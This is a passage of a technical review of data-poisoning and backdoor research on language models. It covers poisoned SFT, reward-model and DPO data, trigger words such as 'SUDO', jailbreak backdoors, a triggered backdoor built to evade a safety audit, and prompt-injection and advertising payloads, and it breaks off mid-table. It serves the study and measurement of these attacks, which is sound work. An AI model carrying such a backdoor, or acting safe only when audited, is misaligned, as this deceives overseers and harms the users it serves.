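Testing right after SFT is appropriate when the developer releases the model at that point, as Alpaca's did. A pipeline like Olmo 3's continues with preference training and reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that some developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, but deliberately limited their study to the instruction stage. Later stages can greatly weaken a backdoor. The one that Sanderson and colleagues planted during SFT almost never worked after clean PPO. When more training follows, a success rate measured right after SFT is therefore likely to overestimate the rate in the released model.

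Most base models have had little training in refusing, so they start out fairly likely to comply with harmful requests, and the poison has less to change. This should make a jailbreak backdoor (one that makes the model comply with harmful requests) easier to learn and raise its ASR. But the clean-trained twin may comply too, in which case the attack lift is small even though the ASR is high. The effect of missing refusals also depends on the starting checkpoint, since some recent base models, such as Apertus 1.5, already refuse. It matters little for an attack like AutoPoison's, because chat models don't generally refuse to mention McDonald's. Measuring the size of this effect requires a controlled comparison of base and chat checkpoints.

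In this setup, the model also learns nearly all of its assistant behaviour from one small dataset. For example, when the clean-trained OPT model in the AutoPoison experiments was asked for its favourite comic strip, it replied that "as an AI" it had no personal preferences, a manner it presumably picked up from the GPT-4 responses it was trained on. Poisoning 1% of those responses therefore poisons 1% of the model's training in how to answer people. The 520 examples that Yan and colleagues used would make up only about 0.02% of the 2.15 million prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data, and a 1% share would require about 21,500.

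That difference may matter less than it seems if the main finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* applies here too, namely that an attack needs about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments on chat models, this held as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which is still far short of 2.15 million. Anyone applying a small-dataset result to a large developer should test the same number of poisoned examples with several amounts of clean data.

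Small datasets also encourage training for more epochs. Wan and colleagues trained for ten, so their 100 poisoned examples gave the model 1,000 exposures to the poison. Stopping after two epochs cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 4.5 points. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect, reducing success to 29.9%. A poison count is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the number of epochs and the learning rate.

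The learning rate may also explain a result in PoisonForge. Most of its experiments use LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones frozen. Across three models, the attack success rate averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues argue that full training dilutes the poison across many more weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Computing the loss on the instructions as well as the responses also cut the average success rate, from 38.6% to 17.7%. An experimenter who wants to reproduce a particular developer's training should copy these settings from the developer's recipe.

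A weak model can instead lower the attack success rate (ASR). In Kim and Lee's experiments, the trigger "cf" made Qwen3-1.7B rude 7.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the smaller model struggled to recognise the trigger. Small models may also lack the skill to produce a demanding payload (the behaviour the attacker wants), such as working code with a hidden flaw. A low ASR on a small base model is therefore poor evidence that a developer's much stronger model would be safe.

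### Why jailbreaks are hard to score before safety training

The near-constant-number paper argues in Appendix B that a jailbreak backdoor can't be measured before a model has had safety training. The team wanted to watch a backdoor develop during pretraining, and a jailbreak would have been their ideal test. But a model that has only learned to continue text is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text even without poisoning, so doing this after the trigger doesn't show whether the poison worked.

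A jailbreak backdoor can only be scored once the model has learned to refuse. To score one planted in pretraining, the team would have had to finish every pretraining run and then add instruction and safety training, and they could not have tracked the backdoor's progress in between.

So the team chose a payload that is abnormal at every stage: after the trigger, the model switches from English to German. Neither a base model nor a chat model has a reason to do this in the middle of an English passage, so the experimenter can measure the backdoor at any checkpoint. The team adds that a change of language is easy to check objectively, and that a more capable model won't score higher merely because it writes better answers. Harmfulness scores can be inflated in this way.

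The argument is about pretraining, but it also applies to SFT when the instruction data contains few or no refusals. Training a base model on such data produces a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not learned to refuse harmful ones. Poison that trains this model to comply after a trigger then teaches it almost nothing new, because it already complies without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues avoided this problem because their SFT data included refusals.

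The measured attack success rate (ASR) of a base model that doesn't refuse may not be close to 100%, because a judge may mark the model's rambling as a failed attack. If poisoned supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give proper answers, its ASR will rise even if the trigger does nothing. The poisoned model therefore needs to be compared with a copy of the base model fine-tuned on clean data, rather than with the untouched base model.

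Payloads vary in how abnormal they are. A clean model will sometimes name McDonald's when a user asks about famous companies, and it may well mention birds, one of PoisonForge's target words, in a poem. Sun and colleagues checked that their models never used the target words on unrelated tasks before fine-tuning, but that check didn't cover poems. Without the clean-trained rate for the poem task, a reader can't convert their ASR into attack lift.

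A payload that is always abnormal, such as switching to German, solves the measurement problem and is useful for studying how many examples a model needs to learn a trigger. However, it is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak would get past a developer's safety training, which directly rewards models for refusing harmful requests but isn't designed to discourage switching languages.

### What the setup is good for, and the controls it needs

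Poisoning a base model's first SFT takes relatively little compute, so it is practical to vary one thing at a time. Shu and colleagues trained 48 models for their main results, and the largest took about 14 hours each on two GPUs. The setup works well for comparing triggers, payloads and numbers of poisoned examples on a single checkpoint. It also measures the backdoor present when an SFT contractor passes the model to the next stage of training.

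This setup is also useful for testing data filters. Wan and colleagues tried removing the training examples that a model found hardest to predict, since mislabelled poison tends to be among them. The result depended heavily on which checkpoint scored the examples. With a model trained for two epochs on the poisoned data, they had to discard 6.3% of the dataset to remove half of the poison. With the starting checkpoint, before any training on that data, they had to discard 22.4%. After six epochs they had to discard 53.2%, because the model had by then learned the poisoned examples too. When they retrained on the data filtered by the two-epoch model, the attack success rate was still 35.2%.

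Each of these uses requires a twin model trained on clean data. The table below compares the clean twins with the poisoned models in two of the papers, with the lift calculated from the published rates.

| Payload and trigger | Clean-trained twin | Poisoned model | Attack lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply after "cf" (Kim and Lee, Llama2-7B) | 0.0% | 83.5% | 83.5 points |
| Refusal after "cf" (same model) | 3.2% | 87.6% | 84.4 points |
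| Refusal after a rewritten sentence structure (same model) | 33.0% | 87.2% | 54.2 points |
| Negative answer about Biden (Yan and colleagues, Llama 7B) | 0.5% | 44.5% | 44.0 points |
| Negative answer about OpenAI (same model) | 4.0% | 72.0% | 68.0 points |
| Negative answer about abortion (same model) | 8.5% | 32.0% | 23.5 points |

The two refusal attacks have almost the same ASR, but their lifts differ by 30 points. The clean model already refused a third of the requests that Kim and Lee had rewritten with an unusual sentence structure, probably because the rewriting garbled some of them. In their example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement that contains no request.

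Yan and colleagues trained two kinds of twin, one on the ordinary Alpaca data alone and the other on that data plus the attacker's questions about Biden, OpenAI or abortion, paired with normal answers. The table uses the second kind, which is the better comparison because it separates the effect of the slanted answers from the effect of seeing more questions on the topic. The two kinds gave similar results here, but they might not when the clean data contains little about the trigger topic.

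The untriggered test prompts should include some that closely resemble triggered ones. Yan and colleagues asked the same kinds of question about other topics, and the near-constant-number paper used phrases similar to the trigger. In that paper's pretraining experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary prompts but sometimes switched language after a similar phrase. A low average rate can also obscure a much higher rate in some cases. In PoisonForge, the target word appeared in 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks on average, but in 6.6% in the worst case.

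For a jailbreak backdoor, the SFT data must also contain refusals of harmful requests that lack the trigger. Without them, the poison may teach the model to comply with every harmful request, whether or not the trigger is present. "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" matched every poisoned example with a harmful question that had no trigger and got a refusal. Its experiments fine-tuned chat models, but the same mixture can be used in a base model's SFT.

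To imitate a particular developer, the experimenter should use about the same proportion of safety data as that developer, which is roughly 5% of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. The experimenter should first train a model on the same data without the poison and test it. If that model still complies with most harmful requests, the experimenter should add more or better refusals to the data before training the poisoned model.

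## Poisoning preference data in the middle of the pipeline

An attacker who poisons SFT data writes the response that the model learns to give, but one who poisons preference data can only rank one response above another, and the model may be unlikely to give either. How much preference poisoning changes the model's answers depends partly on the checkpoint that preference training starts from, which plays a different role in PPO than in DPO.

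### The objectives

Each item of preference data has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A reward model $r_\phi$ gives each response a score, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the two responses, so the same formula trains the reward model to score the harmful response higher when the trigger is present. The starting checkpoint supplies only the initial weights. Developers can build the reward model from the SFT checkpoint by adding a layer that outputs a single number, as Rando and Tramèr did in *Universal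 Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).

PPO then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses the model samples. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The starting checkpoint therefore affects both terms. Its weights determine which responses the model samples at first, and its frozen copy serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which determines which responses the penalty discourages the model from moving toward.

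DPO skips the reward model and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\right], \qquad m_\theta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin $m_\theta$ measures how much more the probability of the preferred response has risen during training than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The starting checkpoint again serves as both the initial weights and the reference, but DPO takes its responses from the dataset instead of sampling them from the model.

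### Why every DPO pair starts with equal weight

Because the reference model is frozen, only the $\pi_\theta$ terms contribute to the gradient of the margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m_\theta)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

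The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the pair's weight. Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both ratios in the margin equal 1 and $m_\theta = 0$. Every pair, clean or poisoned, then has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and a weight of $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. This holds for any starting checkpoint, regardless of how often it refuses.

In SFT, by contrast, the initial loss measures how improbable the poisoned answer is under the starting checkpoint. In the earlier invented example, the loss on the first word of a compliant answer was 0.69 for a base model and 4.61 for an aligned chat model. DPO's initial loss doesn't provide this information, but the checkpoint still affects the update because the gradients of the log probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and the pairs' weights diverge as soon as training begins.

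The checkpoint matters again when the model generates an answer. Rearranging the margin gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{m_\theta}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the margin of a poisoned pair to 1. The odds of the harmful response against the refusal have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting checkpoint made the refusal 100 times as likely as the harmful response, the harmful response is now about 220 times as likely as the refusal. If the refusal started out a million times as likely, it is still about 45 times as likely as the harmful response. The DPO loss on the pair is 0.31 in both cases, so an experimenter who watches only the training loss cannot tell the two models apart.

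### PPO can only reinforce what the model samples

A poisoned reward model may give a harmful answer a very high score, but PPO can't use that score until the language model produces such an answer. If each sampled response to a triggered harmful request has probability $p$ of complying, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent samples complies is $1-(1-p)^n$.

The harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, which several of these experiments use, has about 42,500 pairs, so poisoning 0.5% of it gives 212 triggered prompts and poisoning 5% gives about 2,127. The table assumes that PPO samples one response to each triggered prompt. The values of $p$ are invented.

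| Chance of complying per response | At least one compliant answer, 212 prompts | At least one compliant answer, 2,127 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% (0.2 expected) | 88% (2 expected) |
| 1% | 88% (2 expected) | Nearly 100% (21 expected) |
| 10% | Nearly 100% (21 expected) | Nearly 100% (213 expected) |

In the smaller attack, a model that complies once in a thousand attempts would probably never produce a compliant response to reward, while one that complies once in ten would produce about 21 in a single pass through the prompts.

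This explanation of why the starting checkpoint should matter in PPO is theoretical, since none of the experiments below varied $p$ while holding everything else fixed. The calculation also ignores that $p$ changes during training, that one rewarded answer may not be enough to shift the model, and that a reward model that gives partial credit for hesitant refusals could lead the model toward compliance in small steps.

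The explanation is a reason to check whether the SFT data was clean in any PPO experiment. If that data included the poisoned examples, the model has already been trained to comply after the trigger, and $p$ may be high before PPO starts.

### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned language model

Rando and Tramèr ran the standard experiment on poisoning preference data for PPO. They started from the Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. They then trained reward models on the harmlessness data and ran PPO. To poison a pair, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

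The reward model was easy to corrupt. With the trigger present, the clean 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer response higher in 73.3% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data lowered this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so an ordinary test of the reward model would have missed the attack.

The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. At both model sizes, Rando and Tramèr had to poison at least 5% of the data for the backdoor to appear, ten times the rate that had reversed most of the reward model's judgments when the trigger was present. They could lower the rate to 3% by running PPO for two epochs, though the backdoor then worked less well. A rate of 3% was also enough when they poisoned only requests about murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

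They say they included the poisoned examples in the SFT data for simplicity. A footnote adds that the attack also works after clean SFT, but the main results assume an attacker who could poison both the SFT and preference data. SFT on the poisoned data alone did not produce a backdoor that generalised to new prompts and topics, so PPO was necessary for that generalisation. The poisoned SFT could still have helped by making compliant answers more common when PPO began.

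Two other features of the design favour the attacker. First, PPO reused the prompts from the preference data, including the triggers. If a developer ran PPO on new prompts, the trigger would probably never appear at that stage, so the reward model's backdoor would not affect the language model. Second, Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels.

Rando and Tramèr measured harmfulness as the average score that a clean reward model gave to answers to 224 prompts, not as an attack success rate. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that it couldn't affect the score. They also ran the essential control and found that adding "SUDO" had no effect on a cleanly trained model.

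In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO with a simpler method. The language model samples 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the chosen responses. They repeated this three times. Their language model was FLAN-T5 XXL, which was already instruction-tuned on a wide range of tasks, so it was neither a base model nor an aligned chat model. They poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's data.

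The attack had no trigger and was meant to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light whatever the prompt. It succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset. An attack counted as successful if the share of answers showing this behavior trended upward and reached at least 10%. On HH-RLHF, every positive-sentiment attack reached at least 95%. In five of the negative cases, the rate was still 3% or less after three rounds.

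Baumgärtner and colleagues also measured how often each poisoned SFT model produced the desired mention before any reward-based selection. Every attack with a rate above 5.3% succeeded. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a clean language model that already mentions the subject about that often. At 5.3%, the formula above gives an 82% chance that at least one of 32 samples contains the mention. This is consistent with the sampling explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they never tested an attack that poisoned only the reward model.

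They approximated the reverse case by using a clean reward model to select from the poisoned language model's samples. The reward model rarely selected the attacker's answers until most of the samples contained them. Using separate sources for SFT and reward-model data would therefore make this attack harder.

### Poisoned pairs in DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, applied the same label-swapping attack to DPO. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, ran SFT and then DPO, and took the poisoned pairs from the same harmlessness data. In describing their training setup, they don't say whether the SFT data was clean, so it's unclear whether DPO planted the backdoor or strengthened an existing one.

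In their abstract, Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast DPO, which they could poison with 0.5% of the data, with PPO, which needed at least 4%. The comparison is uneven because the 0.5% attack used carefully selected pairs, while the PPO figure comes from random ones. With random pairs, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%.

To select the pairs, they trained a model with DPO on clean data, calculated each pair's margin and poisoned the pairs with the largest margins. They needed the clean run because every margin is zero at the starting checkpoint. The gradient formula suggests why the selection works. If clean training has raised a pair's margin to 3, its gradient has a weight of only 0.05. Swapping the pair's responses changes the margin to −3 and the weight to 0.95, so the poisoned pair strongly opposes what the model has learned from the clean ones.

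The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for the poisoned Llama 2 model.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With random poison in only 0.1% of the pairs, the ratings were between 1.72 and 2.30, so a rating of about 2 probably indicates little or no attack. By that standard, the 0.5% attack did almost nothing after two epochs and needed several more to have a clear effect. The selection also assumes that the attacker can train a copy of the victim model on its clean data, which is far beyond what an ordinary annotator could do. The best pairs often differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top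 0.5%, but Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

Lowering $\beta$ made the attack more effective, which agrees with the odds formula, where the same margin produces a larger change when $\beta$ is smaller. Researchers who copy a developer's pipeline should therefore copy its $\beta$ too.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of starting checkpoints. It puts 22 models through clean SFT and then poisoned DPO, which isolates the preference stage better than the other studies' designs do. The models appear to be base releases, although their names in the paper don't always make this clear. One attack poisons 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs so that the model mentions Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration in response to the trigger "What do you think?"

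Fu and colleagues define attack success as how often the poisoned model mentions the target when triggered, minus how often the same model trained on clean data does. This is close to attack lift, although the definition doesn't specify whether the clean model's prompts contain the trigger. Average attack success across the four targets ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen1.5-14B. The data, trigger and training settings were held constant, so the choice of model alone could determine whether the attack appeared to fail or succeed.

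The average for one model can also hide large differences between targets. Llama 3 8B scored 86.1 points for Trump and 5.6 for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that targets may be easier to inject if clean models already mention them more often. This roughly holds in Llama 3 8B, where the clean model mentioned Trump 36 times in 8,552 answers and Tesla 5 times. It fails in Qwen1.5-14B, where the attack worked best for Starbucks, which the clean model never mentioned. Changing the trigger to "SUDO" raised the Tesla result in Llama 3 8B from 5.6 to 96.6 points, so a low score may mean only that the trigger was too ordinary to stand out.

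A second attack, on a different dataset, lowers the quality of triggered answers. It greatly reduced the models' helpfulness but affected their honesty much less. Neither of the main attacks tests refusals directly. In a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B that included harmlessness, DPO and four related methods were all vulnerable. One of the four, SimPO, has no reference model, so the starting checkpoint affects its pair weights from the first step. Dropping the reference model made little difference in that one test, where average attack success was 27.6 points for SimPO and 30.0 for DPO.

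Fu and colleagues also moved the mention-injecting poison from DPO to SFT. Attack success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points for Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama 3 8B and from 81.9 to 96.7 for Qwen1.5-14B. The models differed much less under SFT than under DPO, so a ranking of models by resistance to preference poisoning shouldn't be taken as a ranking of resistance to poisoning in general. The appendix that gives these results doesn't specify whether DPO followed the poisoned SFT.

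### A learned preference that rarely reaches the answer

In an appendix to their BenchDoor paper, Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the poisoned preference and whether it acted on it. They took public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned on clean HH-RLHF data, and ran one epoch of DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response took a negative stance toward AI, and the rejected response gave similar information without that stance.

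| | Pythia-2.8B before DPO | Pythia-2.8B after DPO | Qwen2.5-7B before DPO | Qwen2.5-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's response is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the preference almost perfectly on the training pairs, but Qwen expressed it in only 7% of its answers to new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO trains the model on the relative probability of two responses and doesn't directly maximise the probability of the poisoned one. A model can rank the attacker's response above the one it was paired with while a third kind of answer remains more likely than either.

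The two rows also use different prompts, one set from training and the other new, so the models may have memorised the training pairs. Calculating the same preference on unseen pairs would help to separate these explanations. A preference still close to 100% would mean that the bottleneck is generation, while a sharp fall would mean that the preference had not generalised.

Wu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the SFT checkpoint and did not train a matching model with clean DPO, so the increases of 29 and 6 points are not attack lifts. The team also ran each configuration only once.

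### Starting from a finished chat model

In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present PoisonedAlign, a method for making models more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that the model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own. They started with four released chat models, including Llama-3-8b-Instruct and Gemma-7b-it, and gave them another round of DPO on 1,000 clean pairs plus 100 poisoned ones, with no new SFT beforehand. The poisoned pairs reward the model for following the inserted instruction instead of the user's.

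On the stricter of two measures, the attack succeeds only if the model completes the inserted task and not the original one. With HH-RLHF as the clean data, Gemma's average score rose from 0.22 after clean training to 0.54 after poisoned training. For Llama-2-7b-chat, it rose from 0.27 to 0.39. Shao and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack this way.

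They also tried SFT on Llama-3-8b-Instruct, with these results on the same measure:

| Training | Clean data | Clean-trained model | Poisoned model | Attack lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| SFT | HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| DPO | ORCA-DPO | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SFT | ORCA-DPO | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Here poisoning was more effective during DPO than during SFT, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found. On ORCA-DPO, much of the difference in lift comes from the clean models. The two poisoned models scored within 0.05 of each other, but the model was more vulnerable after clean SFT than after clean DPO.

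Rando and Tramèr's method had almost no effect when Shao and colleagues adapted it for comparison. The test measured prompt injection, so the result isn't evidence that finished chat models resist jailbreak backdoors.

### How these designs bias the result

The six designs differ in nearly every choice that affects the starting point.

| Experiment | Starting checkpoint | SFT before preference training | Preference method | Final measurement |
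|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 base models | Included the poison | Reward model and PPO | After PPO |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 | Included the poison | Reward model and best of 32 | After three rounds |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Three 7B models, apparently base | Clean or poisoned not specified | DPO | After DPO |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, apparently base | Clean | DPO | After DPO |
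| Wu and colleagues | Two public SFT checkpoints | Clean, done by others | DPO | After DPO |
| Shao and colleagues | Four released chat models | None added | DPO | After DPO |

A checkpoint whose only post-training is SFT on HH-RLHF is likely to refuse weakly, because the preferred response in a harmlessness pair is only the less harmful of the two and may not be a refusal. In Rando and Tramèr's clean runs, PPO made the models' answers considerably less harmful than SFT had. Starting from such a checkpoint probably inflates the measured success of a jailbreak backdoor, because PPO has more compliant answers to reinforce and DPO has to reverse odds that favor refusal less strongly. A model whose developer includes safety data in the SFT mix, as Olmo's does, may be harder to attack.

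Weak refusals can reduce attack lift when an experiment ends with SFT, but they needn't in this setup, because clean preference training can teach the clean twin to refuse while the poisoned model learns an exception. The lift then combines the effect of the poison with whatever the clean pairs taught the twin, so readers need to know the compliance rate at the SFT checkpoint to interpret it. Experimenters can measure this rate by sampling several answers to each triggered prompt before preference training starts, which takes little compute. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, would miss the rare compliant answers that PPO could reinforce. The rate matters less in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't test refusals.

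If an experiment starts from a finished chat model, the reference model has already been through the developer's own preference training. The experiment therefore represents a company that gives someone else's chat model another round of preference training. If it is used as a stand-in for the developer's original preference stage, its results are biased in a direction that is hard to predict. The model's existing refusals should make a jailbreak harder to plant, but Shao and colleagues' 1,000 clean pairs compete with the poisoned pairs much less than the roughly 260,000 pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage would, and better instruction-following may help some attacks.

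Borrowed preference data also makes an experiment less realistic, even when the checkpoint is right. The responses in HH-RLHF come from Anthropic's 2022 models, whereas a real annotator would usually compare responses from the developer's own current model. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently if they collected fresh data during training. The more closely an experiment is meant to represent a particular developer, the stronger the case for sampling new response pairs from the SFT checkpoint and then poisoning their labels.

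A corrupted reward model doesn't always produce a corrupted chatbot, though some papers can leave that impression. Rando and Tramèr report both results, but a reader who took only the 0.5% figure would underestimate by a factor of ten how much poison is needed to corrupt the chatbot. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' negative-sentiment attacks on HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models scored the attacker's reply above the original preferred one 80% of the time on average, yet two of the six language models gave the kind of reply the attacker wanted less than 2% of the time. DPO has no separate reward model, but the share of training pairs on which the model prefers the attacker's response can mislead in the same way, as the 99.6% and 7% for Qwen show. These measurements help find where an attack stalls, but they aren't attack success rates.

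All four DPO experiments take their main measurement straight after DPO. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, the reinforcement learning that follows might weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged, or strengthen it if the rewards favour the same behaviour. A result from the DPO checkpoint doesn't show which of these would happen.

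## Poisoning a customer's final fine-tune of an aligned chat model

A customer who fine-tunes a released chat model starts from the developer's finished model and usually deploys the result without training it again. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, so an experimenter has to distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of safety.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

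With open weights, the experimenter downloads a chat model, usually one with "Instruct", "Chat" or "IT" in its name. They mix poisoned examples into ordinary prompts and responses, run SFT using the model's own chat template, and test the result. They control the learning rate, the number of epochs and the random seed, so they can train a comparison model on clean data with identical settings. They can also save a checkpoint every few updates to track how the model stops refusing requests.

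With a fine-tuning service, the experimenter uploads a file of conversations, chooses a model and pays the provider to train it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), the number of epochs was the only setting the researchers could change on OpenAI's service. Using a service is closer to what a paying customer would do, but the results are harder to explain. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poison than Llama. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was the model's size, the learning rate or a training method such as LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't publish those details.

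### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
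| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it took only five updates to the weights.

These runs had no trigger, so they represent a malicious customer who wants a model that answers anything. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also tested a backdoor that such a customer could use to get past a safety audit. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with a trigger, paired with compliant answers, and 100 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The tuned model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of test requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have seen a model almost as safe as the original. Fine-tuning on 100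 harmful examples with no trigger or refusals had produced such answers to 91.8% of test requests.

The 63.3% was compared with the original model's result on untriggered requests, so it is not an attack lift. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on two open chat models and also tested the original models with the trigger. On triggered requests, the poisoned fine-tune raised Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.7% to 90.9% and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT from 1.8% to 82.3%. The trigger therefore did nothing before the fine-tune, but measuring its effect after a clean fine-tune would require a copy of each model trained without the poison.

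### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One dataset trained the models to comply with harmful requests, another trained them to show a political bias, and a third added a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

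The starting checkpoints were probably chat models, since the paper says the models had "all undergone safety fine-tuning". But it lists them only by series, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, which also include base models. The team also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service, and those were certainly chat models.

Larger models learned more from the harmful-request and political-bias datasets. For the harmful-request dataset, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Larger versions of Gemma 2, however, appeared less susceptible.

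Bowen and colleagues scored each model by how much it changed from its own starting checkpoint. This removes initial differences in harmfulness between models, but the score still includes any loss of refusals caused by the clean examples. They acknowledge that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. The political-bias result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because larger models still learned more there, even though refusals matter much less.

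### Reasoning models

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on people who download a public dataset of worked reasoning to make a chat model better at hard problems. The attacker alters the reasoning in a few examples before publishing the dataset. The questions and correct final answers are left unchanged, so a check of the answers would find nothing wrong.

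The team started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained it for three epochs on 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. In one attack, the altered reasoning about chemistry problems mentioned a fictional textbook, and the tuned model recommended that book to people who asked how to study chemistry. In another, the altered chemistry reasoning included an advertisement for a VPN service, and the model produced the advertisement when users asked about online privacy.

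| Attacker's aim | Poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|
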